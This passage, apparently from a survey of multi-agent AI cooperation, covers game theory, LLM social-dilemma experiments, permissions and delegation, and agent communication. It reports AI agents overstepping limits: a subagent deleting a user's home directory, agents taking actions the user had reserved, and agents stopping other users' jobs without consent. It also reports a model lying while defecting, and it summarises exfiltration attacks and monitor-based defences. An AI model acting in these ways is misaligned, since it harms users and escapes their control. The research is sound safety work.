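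The threat is credible because A can do no better than skip when B always skips. But it fails if the agents know which round is last. They would both skip in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by skipping in the one before, and so on back to the first. The strategy behind the threat, called a *grim trigger*, also punishes accidental skips. If each agent skips by mistake 1% of the time, cooperation is more likely than not to end within 35 rounds.

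With *reputation*, agents change partners every round and can see each new partner's record. Suppose every agent starts in good standing and permanently loses it by skipping tests when paired with another agent in good standing. Paired agents write tests if both are in good standing and skip them otherwise. The arithmetic is the same as for repetition, but the punishment comes from agents that A has never met.

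The record has to show why an agent skipped. If C skips when paired with B, a known skipper, C is punishing B, but an agent that sees only C's record can't tell this from cheating. *CoopEval* therefore tests one version that shows an agent its partner's past rounds and another that also shows the histories of the partner's past partners, and of their partners.

A *mediator* acts for any agent that delegates its choice, following a plan it publishes beforehand. Suppose the mediator chooses to write tests on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to skip them on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. A's payoff is listed first.

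| | B writes | B skips | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A writes** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both agents delegate, each gets 2, and an agent that stopped delegating would get at most 1. Delegating never gives an agent less than skipping, and it gives more if the partner delegates too. This works because the mediator doesn't write tests for an agent that delegates alone. If it did, B could skip and get 3 whenever its partner delegated.

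A *contract* changes agents' payoffs through payments between them. Suppose that under one contract, each agent that writes tests collects 2 from the other. If both write tests, the payments cancel.

| | B writes | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A skips** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Writing is now each agent's dominant strategy, and all the money stays between them. Holmstrom's limit on rules that share out the whole output doesn't apply, because the payments depend on what each agent did and not just on total output. However, both agents have to sign the contract. *CoopEval* cites a proof that the prisoner's dilemma remains unsolved if each agent can only promise payments without the other's acceptance.

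The paper's main theorem generalizes these examples to any game with a Nash equilibrium s\* and a joint action a that gives every player more than s\* does. Mediators and contracts can support the payoffs of a in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if the probability of another round is high enough. For the simpler version of reputation, the paper proves only a Nash equilibrium, in which the threat of punishment needn't be credible. All the proofs rely on the players returning to s\* if anyone departs from the plan. For mediators and contracts, the proofs also cover an earlier stage in which the players propose designs and vote on them.

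This is only partial implementation, because universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Agents that avoid dominated strategies would still delegate to the mediator in the table, where skipping is dominated. When the game is repeated, always skipping isn't dominated, because it is the best reply to a partner that always skips.

### Six models under each mechanism

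*CoopEval*'s experiments use four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players share 1.5 units for every unit that one of them contributes. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. Both would earn 5 if both charged 5, but each has a reason to undercut the other until both charge 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does.

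The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All are older than the models in Perrault and Wilder's experiments. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points and left out the games' names. The models played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, and players saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, every player proposed a design, and the group voted to choose one.

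The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from universal cooperation. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more gained a larger share of the population.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
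|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, simpler record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Selection reduced cooperation further by driving out GPT-4o. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, selection instead raised the share of cooperative outcomes to 90–100%.

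Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In that game, a mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates needs all three players to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to. When selection removed the models that handled the mechanisms badly, the gap between contracts and mediators disappeared. This is encouraging for principals who switch to whatever model earns them the most. But selection could choose only among these six models, none of which was built to exploit a mechanism. *CoopEval* leaves agents fine-tuned for that purpose to later work.

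Cooperation fell when partners changed, although in theory reputation can support it. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Giving them the fuller record that the proof requires made them cooperate less, and so did raising the chance of another round, which should have made a good reputation more valuable. They probably weren't following anything like the strategy in the proof.

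Contracts also benefit some models more than others, which the averages don't show. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the universal-cooperation payoff, which is possible only at the other players' expense. Claude earned 56%, and in the public goods game its average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice", and its principal might reasonably refuse to let it sign contracts.

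*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a different ranking, based on a simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods, needed the other two, and bartered with their neighbours for 200 rounds. An agent could take its partner's goods without handing over its own. In round 51, Ng and Shen began adding programs that always cheated, and there were 16 by the end.

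| Mechanism | Total payoff per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |

The agents remembered how their partners had behaved, so even the condition with only messages included repeated interaction, and contracts may have had less to add than in *CoopEval*. Contracts also slowed trade, since each one needed a proposal and a signature. The agents made 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They breached 21% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was twice what a traded unit brought. Using the mediator took one action and was free.

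Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. When they later replaced the simple cheaters with saboteurs run by a language model, the first version raised the honest agents' payoff by 14%. The 7% shortfall for contracts could therefore be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the large drop in trade.

### Contracts that can't cover everything

The contracts in *CoopEval* could refer to every action in the game, but in real work some actions are hard for an outsider to check. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't say what to do in every contingency. Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this idea to a single principal and its agent, since a reward function also unavoidably leaves cases out. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, apply it to several agents. They argue that when contracts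 are incomplete, no realistic mechanism can bring self-interested agents to the best total outcome, but that agents that care about the group can reach it.

Suppose the host can check that a module has tests, but not how good they are. Writing thorough tests lowers the author's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, as before. Writing thin tests lowers the author's payoff by ½ and raises the partner's by 1. Each agent gets 2 if both write thorough tests, 1.5 if both write thin tests and 1 if both skip them. A contract can rule out skipping, but each agent still gains ½ by writing thin tests instead of thorough ones, so both write thin tests and each gets ½ less than if both had been thorough.

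In Huang and colleagues' general model, the contract can distinguish groups of situations, which they call cells, but not the situations within a cell. A cell is *incontractible* if no single joint action is best in all of its situations. Their theorem concerns the *cooperation gap* of a mechanism M,

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W_M(ω)]

where ω is the situation, W\* is the best possible total payoff and W_M is the total at the best equilibrium that M leaves to self-interested agents. They prove that this gap is positive for every mechanism in their class.

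The proof derives the gap in one step because it assumes most of the result. The assumed condition, strict incontractibility, is that under every mechanism there is some chance of a situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. The paper acknowledges that this condition fails if contracts are complete, or if payments can be unlimited and depend on the right outcome. The importance of the result therefore depends on how often the condition holds.

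A cell can be incontractible without creating a gap. If the host can't tell ordinary modules from tangled ones, whose tests cost more than they save, no single rule about tests is right for both. But a contract that makes an agent pay its partner the earlier charge of 2 for skipping tests gets the right result in both cases, because each agent knows its own costs. Huang and colleagues' definitions exclude this contract because they require a mechanism to produce the same game in every situation it can't distinguish, and the agent's costs still differ between tangled and ordinary modules. The definitions therefore leave out mechanisms that work by letting agents act on what they know.

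Thin tests are a better case for their argument, since no payment can depend on quality that nobody can verify. B may still notice that A's tests miss bugs, although it can't prove this to the host. If the agents expect to keep working together, B can respond by writing thin tests itself. An agent that cheats gets 2.5 once and 1.5 in each later round, instead of 2 every time, so a grim trigger supports thorough tests if δ is at least 1/2. The gap is hardest to close when agents meet only once and outsiders can't judge the work.

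Huang and colleagues model concern for the group by giving each agent the payoff

V_i = u_i + λW

where W is the total for all agents and λ is the weight that the agent puts on it. Thorough tests lower their author's own payoff by ½ and raise the total by ½, so an agent writes them if λ is at least 1. At that level it counts its partner's payoff half as much as its own. This doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. In the two-agent stag hunt, if both agents hunt hare and one switches to stag, the total falls from 6 to 3, so agents that care only about the total could still be stuck there.

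The experiments covered five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, playing prisoner's dilemmas in which each agent also chose a hidden level of effort. Some prompts told the models to maximize their own payoff, others told them to maximize the group's, and others gave neither instruction. The table gives the average efficiency score, where 100% means the agents always reached the highest possible total payoff.

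| Contract | Own payoff | No instruction | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| In plain language, not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced by a program | 39% | 87% | 100% |

With enforced contracts, agents often cooperated on what the program could check and put less effort into what it couldn't. In a version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts was only 16 points, and could have been chance. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that hidden actions limit what contracts can do. The last column is less informative because it measures how well models maximize the group's total when prompted to do so.

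The behavior of the models given no instruction is harder to explain. Without a contract, four of the five played as if they put little or no weight on the group. Yet after agreeing to a contract that nobody would enforce, the five together scored 89%. Purely self-interested agents would have ignored the contract. If these results carry over to real work, ordinary models may keep informal agreements without special training, as long as their principals don't tell them to be selfish.

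In a simulated fishery where agents shared a stock of fish over many months, making all the agents group-minded raised the total gain by about 120 and made the stock last about four months longer. Enforced contracts did no better than simple conversation, and somewhat worse when the fish regrew at a fixed rate. The agents had set catch limits far below what the stock could sustain, and they seldom renegotiated them.

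### Who chooses the agent's disposition

*CoopEval* studies mechanisms because prosocial prompts and training depend on users and developers wanting them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* likewise notes that such methods can help when providers and users choose to deploy them.

In the thin-tests example, each principal gets 2 if both deploy group-minded agents and 1.5 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 2.5. A selfish agent is the better choice whatever the other principal does, so the choice of agent is a prisoner's dilemma. Huang and colleagues prove that everyone is better off in a strict dilemma if all cooperate than if all defect, but that doesn't give any one principal a reason to be the first to deploy a group-minded agent. They acknowledge that one selfish agent can cause collapse.

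One answer is that principals don't make this choice independently. Many of them use models from the same few developers, so one developer's training could shape the agents on both sides. But a principal can still write its own prompt. In the prisoner's dilemmas without a contract, an instruction to maximize its own payoff brought every model's score to 0%. The other side therefore has little assurance that an agent will keep the disposition it was trained to have.

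A stronger solution is to let agents check each other first. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent could inspect another's source code for the prosocial instruction before agreeing to work with it. Suppose group-minded agents write thorough tests only for partners that pass this check, and minimal tests for the rest. Two group-minded agents then get 2 each, and every other pair gets 1.5 each. A principal never loses by choosing a group-minded agent and sometimes gains, as with delegating to the mediator. The check is therefore itself a mechanism, and it fails if a principal can change the prompt after passing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes evaluating agents for the properties that shape how they affect each other, to inform both design and regulation. A host could also use such evaluations to decide which agents to admit.

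Cooperation might also spread without every principal choosing it. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *You Only Align Once* that, in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single aligned agent can pass cooperative behaviour on to untrained agents just by talking to them. An untrained agent may be easier to persuade than one whose principal has told it to look after itself.

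## Permissions and delegated authority

A host that can't change the rewards or training of other companies' agents can still decide what those agents are able to do on its machines. A permission of this kind works like a reward schedule with only two values. If P_i is the set of actions that the host lets agent i take, the host adds

r_i(a) = 0 if a is in P_i, and −∞ if it isn't

to the agent's payoff. No gain can outweigh −∞, so the host doesn't need to know what the agent wants. The drawback, as with the tangled module, is that a ban makes no exceptions.

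A stated rule also discourages an action, but nobody outside the agent knows by how much. That depends on how strongly the agent's training favours following instructions, whether the rule has reached it, and what it expects to happen if it breaks the rule. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the loss to an agent that had access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorized.

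### Closing a shortcut

The caps that Bergemann and colleagues calculated protect a designer from an agent whose goals the designer doesn't know. Limits can also help when every agent's goal is harmless. Dietrich Braess showed this for road networks in 1968, and the same arithmetic applies to computing jobs.

Suppose 4,000 agents each have one job to run. A job can go through shared machine 1 and then a slow service, or through another slow service and then shared machine 2. Each slow service takes 45 minutes however many jobs use it, while a shared machine takes n/100 minutes when n jobs use it. If the agents split evenly between the two routes, each job takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and an agent that switched routes would finish slightly later.

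Now the host lets jobs pass directly from shared machine 1 to shared machine 2. Even with all 4,000 jobs on it, a shared machine takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes a slow service takes. Every agent therefore uses both shared machines, and every job takes 80 minutes. An agent that went back to an old route would need 85. The host can save every agent 15 minutes by forbidding the direct transfer.

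The ban comes very close to the best possible average, about 64.7 minutes, which would require exactly 500 jobs to take the shortcut. The host could achieve this by charging each job for the delay it causes the others, 22.5 minutes per shared machine, but it would have to measure those delays. A ban needs no such measurement, though whether it helps depends on the number of jobs. With 2,000 jobs, the shortcut cuts everyone's time from 55 minutes to 40. It makes jobs slower only when there are more than 3,000.

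In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied restrictions of this kind, which they called *social laws*. A social law fixes in advance which actions each agent may take in each situation. It is *useful* if every agent can still reach its goals, whichever permitted actions the others take. A traffic rule for robots, for example, closes off many routes but lets each robot reach its destination without a collision. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. They also assumed that agents obey the law, but a host can guarantee obedience only to rules it can enforce.

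### Keeping the option to refuse

Removing an option can also remove a threat. In the earlier example, two coding agents have a host that can't judge the quality of their tests. Each gets 2 per round if both write thorough tests, 1.5 if both write thin ones, and 2.5 if it alone writes thin ones. Suppose each agent can also refuse to work with the other, in which case both get 1 for the features they build alone.

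If an agent cheats once and its partner refuses in every later round, the cheater gets an expected total of 2.5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the probability of another round. An agent that stays thorough gets 2/(1 − δ), which is at least as much when δ is 1/3 or more. The threat of refusal is credible because an agent whose partner refuses gets 1 whatever it does.

Suppose that, to keep work moving, the host forbids agents to refuse a partner. The harshest punishment left is to write thin tests, which, as before, supports cooperation only if δ is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.4, an agent expects 3.33 from staying thorough. It would expect only 3.17 from cheating if its partner could refuse to work with it, but it expects 3.5 when its partner can't. Agents therefore can't sustain thorough testing, and those that settle on thin tests get 1.5 per round instead of 2.

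A duty to keep serving a partner does more damage when it binds only one side. If A's company requires A to write thorough tests for any partner and B's company has no such rule, B can write thin tests forever, getting 2.5 per round while A gets 1. Such a duty is therefore risky unless the host can itself detect and stop the behaviour that agents would otherwise have punished by refusing to serve.

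### Handing over part of one's authority

An agent that delegates a task usually has to pass on some of its permissions. This creates a *delegation chain*, which might run from a user to a coordinating agent to a subagent to a tool. The principle of *least privilege* is that each agent in the chain should hold only the permissions its task needs.

Common software often doesn't follow this principle. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular frameworks for building agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran one framework, inspected the code of two and read the protocol's specification. None of the frameworks has built-in limits on what an agent may delegate or do, and the protocol has partial ones. Both researchers work for a company that sells access control for agents.

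They also simulated a hijacked subagent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. When the subagent had its parent's full credentials, it could take all of them. When each handover narrowed the credentials to the subtask, it could take an average of 1.5. That figure is just the average size of a subtask in the simulation, so the benefit in practice depends on how narrowly agents delegate.

*CAPMAS*, a system by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, narrows permissions by means of an access token, a digital credential that an agent shows to a service. The token carries a list of restrictions and a code. The issuer computes the first code from a secret, and each agent that adds a restriction computes a new code from the old one:

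c₀ = H(secret, "request 123")

c₁ = H(c₀, "projects only")

c₂ = H(c₁, "read only")

H is a function easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A subagent that receives the list and c₂ can add a restriction, but it can't recover c₁, which it would need to remove "read only". When the subagent tries to act, the issuer recomputes the chain from its secret. If anyone has deleted or altered a restriction, the codes don't match. The subagent can therefore do only what every restriction in the list allows.

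Agents can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Doing so took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard that requires a new token from a central server at every handover. The saving matters little for now because a request took 10.8 seconds on average in ten runs of a prototype, and the language models' computation took about ten of those seconds. The issuer also still has to approve each final action.

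The first token must contain every permission the task will need, because nobody further down the chain can add more. Veski and colleagues trained a text-matching model to choose the few permissions that best fit the user's request. In systems with more than 3,100 permissions, it found the complete set for about 91% of requests.

### Two harmless permissions

Suppose one agent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to send mail outside the company. Neither can leak a record alone, but the first can pass one to the second, which can then mail it out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group of agents doesn't necessarily share the safety properties of its members. Blocking all messages between the two agents would prevent this leak, but it would also stop them from sharing other information they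 might need.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway, outside the language models, that checks each action against what the agents have already done. The designer lists pairs of action types that may not occur together in a session. The gateway records the types used and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. For example, once any agent in the chain reads a customer record, no agent in that session can send outside mail if the designer has forbidden that pair. When an agent delegates, the subagent may take only actions permitted to both agents, and both agents' lists of forbidden pairs apply to it.

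Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can then produce a forbidden outcome, under three conditions:

1. Every forbidden outcome requires some pair of action types, and the list includes at least one such pair for each.
2. The gateway handles requests one at a time. If it checked a read and an email at the same moment, each check would find nothing on the record.
3. The list stays fixed during the session.

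Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can also split the leak over two sessions, since each session starts with an empty history. Longer forbidden sequences can catch some indirect leaks, such as reading a record, writing it to a file and then sending it through an internal channel.

The evaluation covers 3,154 instances, including existing attack benchmarks, tests of delegation chains and measurements of how much useful work the agents still do. In one benchmark, the checks blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60% of another 510 attacks succeeded, because each needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 40% of the data thefts succeeded.

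Another test assumed that an attacker had full control of the model. Muruaga inserted the attacker's action after the model's first legitimate one in 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. Without the checks, 75–100% of attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the setting. With the checks, none did. The success rate for attempts to manipulate records, such as changing a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used the same type of action as the user's own task, so a check on types couldn't distinguish them from it.

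The checks also blocked legitimate work. Over 949 combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task 13.9 percentage points less often when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and 8.6 points less often when a simulated person gave approval. This may be partly because the rules ignore the order of the paired actions. If an agent emails a supplier first, a strict rule stops it from reading records afterwards, although the email couldn't have contained them. A user can lift a restriction only when declaring the task, before the session starts.

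### Whether a user's limits survive delegation

Muruaga's tests involve an attacker, whereas Xu and colleagues asked whether agents would stay within a user's limits when nobody was trying to mislead them. In each of their benchmark's 600 office tasks, the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter without sending it, even though it has a tool for faxing letters. In our terms, the limit is a stated rule.

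The experimenters compared a single agent with networks of two to eight peers, and with trees in which supervisors divide the work and pass it down to the agents that use the tools. The table shows averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 0.4% | 85% |
| **Peers** | 0.7% | 86% |
| **One level of supervisors** | 2.7% | 94% |
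| **Two levels** | 11.7% | 98% |
| **Three levels** | 19.8% | 99% |

The number of agents doesn't explain the difference. The three-level tree had eight agents using tools, but eight peers took reserved actions in at most 0.8% of tasks. Xu and colleagues emphasize that supervisors restate the task as they pass it down, and the limit can get lost. When the limit was lost, it was usually at the first handover.

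Lost limits can't be the whole explanation, though. In three-level trees of Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the language model judging the transcripts found the limit weakened or missing in only 1.3%. Unless the judge missed most cases, the agents usually received the limit and broke it anyway. Perhaps an agent given one narrow subtask is more inclined to finish it.

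GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite pattern. Its limits went missing in about 45% of runs, but agents in all-Sol trees took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. This rose to 24.9% when Sol supervised the weaker and cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, a risk that testing Sol alone would not have revealed.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies that check each action before it happens. In the first, a separate model reads the user's original request and writes a policy for every tool, and a monitor compares each action with that policy. This reduced reserved actions in every configuration, while overall completion fell by only 1.6 points. The experiment automatically approved any action that the monitor referred to the user, so these results measure how well the monitor judged actions, not how many violations an attentive user would prevent.

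In the second, each agent passes on a policy that the next one can narrow but not widen, which is the principle behind CAPMAS's tokens. This eliminated reserved actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the task required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. Agents couldn't foresee what those below them would need, so they removed too many permissions, and no later agent could restore them.

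### Copied and divided authority

An added agent can act as a check on the others or simply have the same power they do. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by which groups of participants, human or AI, can together bring about a given outcome. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords or deleting a file outside the project, and applied the list to 13 configurations of three coding tools. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group that could achieve it.

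If a participant can achieve an outcome alone, it scores 1 for that outcome. If the smallest group that needs it has two members it scores 1/2, if three 1/3, and so on. Its *authority* is its average score over all 599 outcomes. In the mode of OpenAI's Codex that asks for approval, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval, so its authority is

(318 + 279/2)/599 ≈ 0.76

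In Full Access mode, the agent can achieve all 599 outcomes alone, so its authority is 1. The mode adds only two outcomes to those the system could already reach. It mainly lets the agent achieve alone the 279 outcomes that previously required the user.

Each subagent that Codex starts also scores 0.76, and the main agent's score stays the same, so the authority is copied. In OpenCode, even a subagent meant for exploring code can achieve every outcome that the main agent can. If each of ten agents independently had a 1% chance of trying to do something harmful that it could do alone, the chance that at least one would try would be about 9.6%.

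Authority is divided when an added agent has to approve the action. In one mode of Gemini CLI, adding a model as a reviewer left the set of 552 achievable outcomes unchanged but raised the average number of participants needed to reach one from 1.01 to 1.99. If two participants each had an independent 1% chance of approving a harmful action, both would approve it 0.01% of the time. However, two copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, and a person who approves every request provides no protection. Chen and colleagues count each reviewer as a separate participant regardless of how careful it is, and they measure which outcomes are possible, not how often they occur.

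A restriction on an agent's permissions limits an outcome only if it covers every way the agent could achieve that outcome. For example, OpenCode's planning mode removes the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it a command line, so the agent can still achieve the same 537 outcomes on its own as in normal mode.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Authority can also be divided because each agent serves a different user. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents work well together when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer. They have trouble when they must interact as peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

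*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, measured how much this arrangement worsens results in four simulated environments with 77 scenarios. In each, several users had competing requests for something they shared. The study compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that received every user's request, with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The table covers three of the environments, with results for Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

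| What the users share | Measure | One agent per user | Coordinator | Team after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A computing budget** | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| **A queue for merging code before a release** | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% | 97%, 97% |
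| **A clinic's full calendar** | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% | 95%, 92% |

In the fourth environment, users shared a group food order or a booking, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. Teams did far worse without messages in this environment and in the one with the computing budget. In the clinic, where agents could leave shared notes on patients, teams without messages did as well as those with messages, or better, for most models.

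A coordinator isn't always an option, because users may not trust one agent with all their requests. The coordinator also holds every user's permissions, so it can harm all of them if it is hijacked or makes a mistake.

With the computing budget, the agents' main problem seems to have been that nobody set priorities. As teams grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Teams with either kind of leader did better than the leaderless team at every size, so the gain didn't depend on taking permissions away from the other agents. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader, as long as they all knew which changes mattered most.

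Clinic teams improved when the agents were told to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. These stated rules worked well, probably because no agent gained anything by ignoring them.

The computing budget also shows a possible drawback of least privilege. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents built on Opus 5 never did. A host could prevent this by letting agents control only their own users' jobs. That would protect individual users but might reduce what the agents achieve overall, because runs with such takeovers usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without them.

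In the group orders, the user's request often arrived too late. In 94–99% of cases, someone sent it to the agent that placed the order, but the agent received it before ordering in only 47–67%. The experimenters reran orders that had failed and counted how many now met the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| **Only a leader may place the order** | 47.4% | 29.4% |
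| **No agent may place the order with messages unread** | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Giving a leader the sole right to order didn't help, because the leader could order too early as easily as any other agent. The third rule worked by making the permission depend on what the agent had read. Paliskara and colleagues also tried instructing the agents not to order early or override each other's choices. Teams of Claude models improved but still did much worse than the coordinator, and the agents kept overriding each other.

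## Communication between agents

A rule that agents must read their messages before acting helps only if they have reason to believe those messages. Suppose B tells A, before either decides what to do, that it will write tests. If B can break its word, the message is *cheap talk*, which doesn't change B's payoffs or bind anyone. If B has signed a contract and will owe A 2 units for skipping the tests, the message describes a *binding commitment*, which has already changed B's payoffs. Messages can also come from a coordinator that privately recommends an action to each agent. Unlike the single agent that Paliskara and colleagues called a coordinator, this one does none of the work, and the agents can ignore its recommendations.

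### Cheap talk

Cheap talk helps when the sender has no reason to mislead, for example when an agent announces a data format it wants the other to match. In the tests game, B gains 2 if A writes tests, whether or not B writes them too. B would therefore promise to write tests even if it planned to skip them, so A learns nothing from the promise.

In the stag hunt, whether an agent's message reveals its plan depends on the payoffs. When a hare is worth 3 whatever the other agent does, an agent that has settled on hare gains nothing by claiming it will hunt stag. But suppose a hare is worth 3.5 when the other agent hunts stag, because there is less competition. Hunting stag together is still the best outcome, at 4 each. However, an agent that distrusts its partner and has settled on hare now wants the partner to hunt stag, so it will say "stag" just as an agent planning to hunt stag would,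 and the message no longer reveals the sender's plan.

Adding cheap talk also never removes an equilibrium, because the agents can keep playing the old one and ignore the messages. If A ignores every message, B has no reason to write anything meaningful, and if B writes nonsense, A does best to ignore it. A new channel may therefore help agents find the good outcome, but it can't turn partial implementation into full implementation.

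Language models often cooperate more after talking than this theory predicts. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), average cooperation in groups with no other structure was 59% without messages, 70% with private messages alone, and 92% when agents could write to the whole group. Grok's rate rose from 4.5% to 95% with communication, while Gemini's fell from 55.5% without messages to 31.5% with only private ones. The paper attributes this to public messages creating norms, while private ones allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce. Qwen reached only 62% even with every channel open, and it lied while defecting.

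Talking can make people more cooperative too. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, cites experiments in which chatting before play raised cooperation by 48 and 57 percentage points. In another experiment it cites, structured binding promises between strangers did not raise cooperation. When a game repeats, cooperation can already be an equilibrium, and chat may simply help the players reach it. Chat can also lead agents to a bad outcome. When Anthropic let its agents communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

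Even agents that want the same thing may fail to tell each other what matters. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups chose wrongly even though honest sharing was in everyone's interest, because agents either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

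### Private recommendations

A coordinator can achieve outcomes that agents can't reach by talking to each other. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a machine, and each runs either a light job or a heavy one. The payoffs, with A's first, come from Robert Aumann's version of Chicken.

| | B runs a light job | B runs a heavy job |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs a light job** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A runs a heavy job** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

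The total payoff is highest when both agents run light jobs, but this isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by switching to a heavy job. In two equilibria, one agent runs a heavy job and the other a light one. In a third, each agent randomises. If B runs a light job with probability p, A's expected payoff is 2 + 4p from a light job and 7p from a heavy one. These are equal at p = 2/3, so each agent runs a light job two-thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

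Now a coordinator draws one of three outcomes with equal probability: both light, only A heavy, or only B heavy. It tells each agent its own part and nothing else. Assume B obeys, and consider what A should do:

- If A hears "heavy", it knows that B heard "light". Obeying brings 7 and switching brings 6.
- If A hears "light", B is equally likely to have heard either word. Obeying brings (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and switching brings (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

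A and B each do best to obey, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Each would average 4.5 if a public coin toss decided which of them ran the heavy job.

This arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974. Let σ(a) be the probability that the coordinator draws joint action a. Then σ is a correlated equilibrium if

Σ σ(a_i, a_−i) · [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(a′_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0

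for every agent i, every recommendation a_i and every alternative a′_i, where the sum runs over everything the others might do. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, since the coordinator can draw each agent's action independently. The condition is also linear in σ, so standard software can find the best correlated equilibrium quickly, whereas Nash equilibria are much harder to compute.

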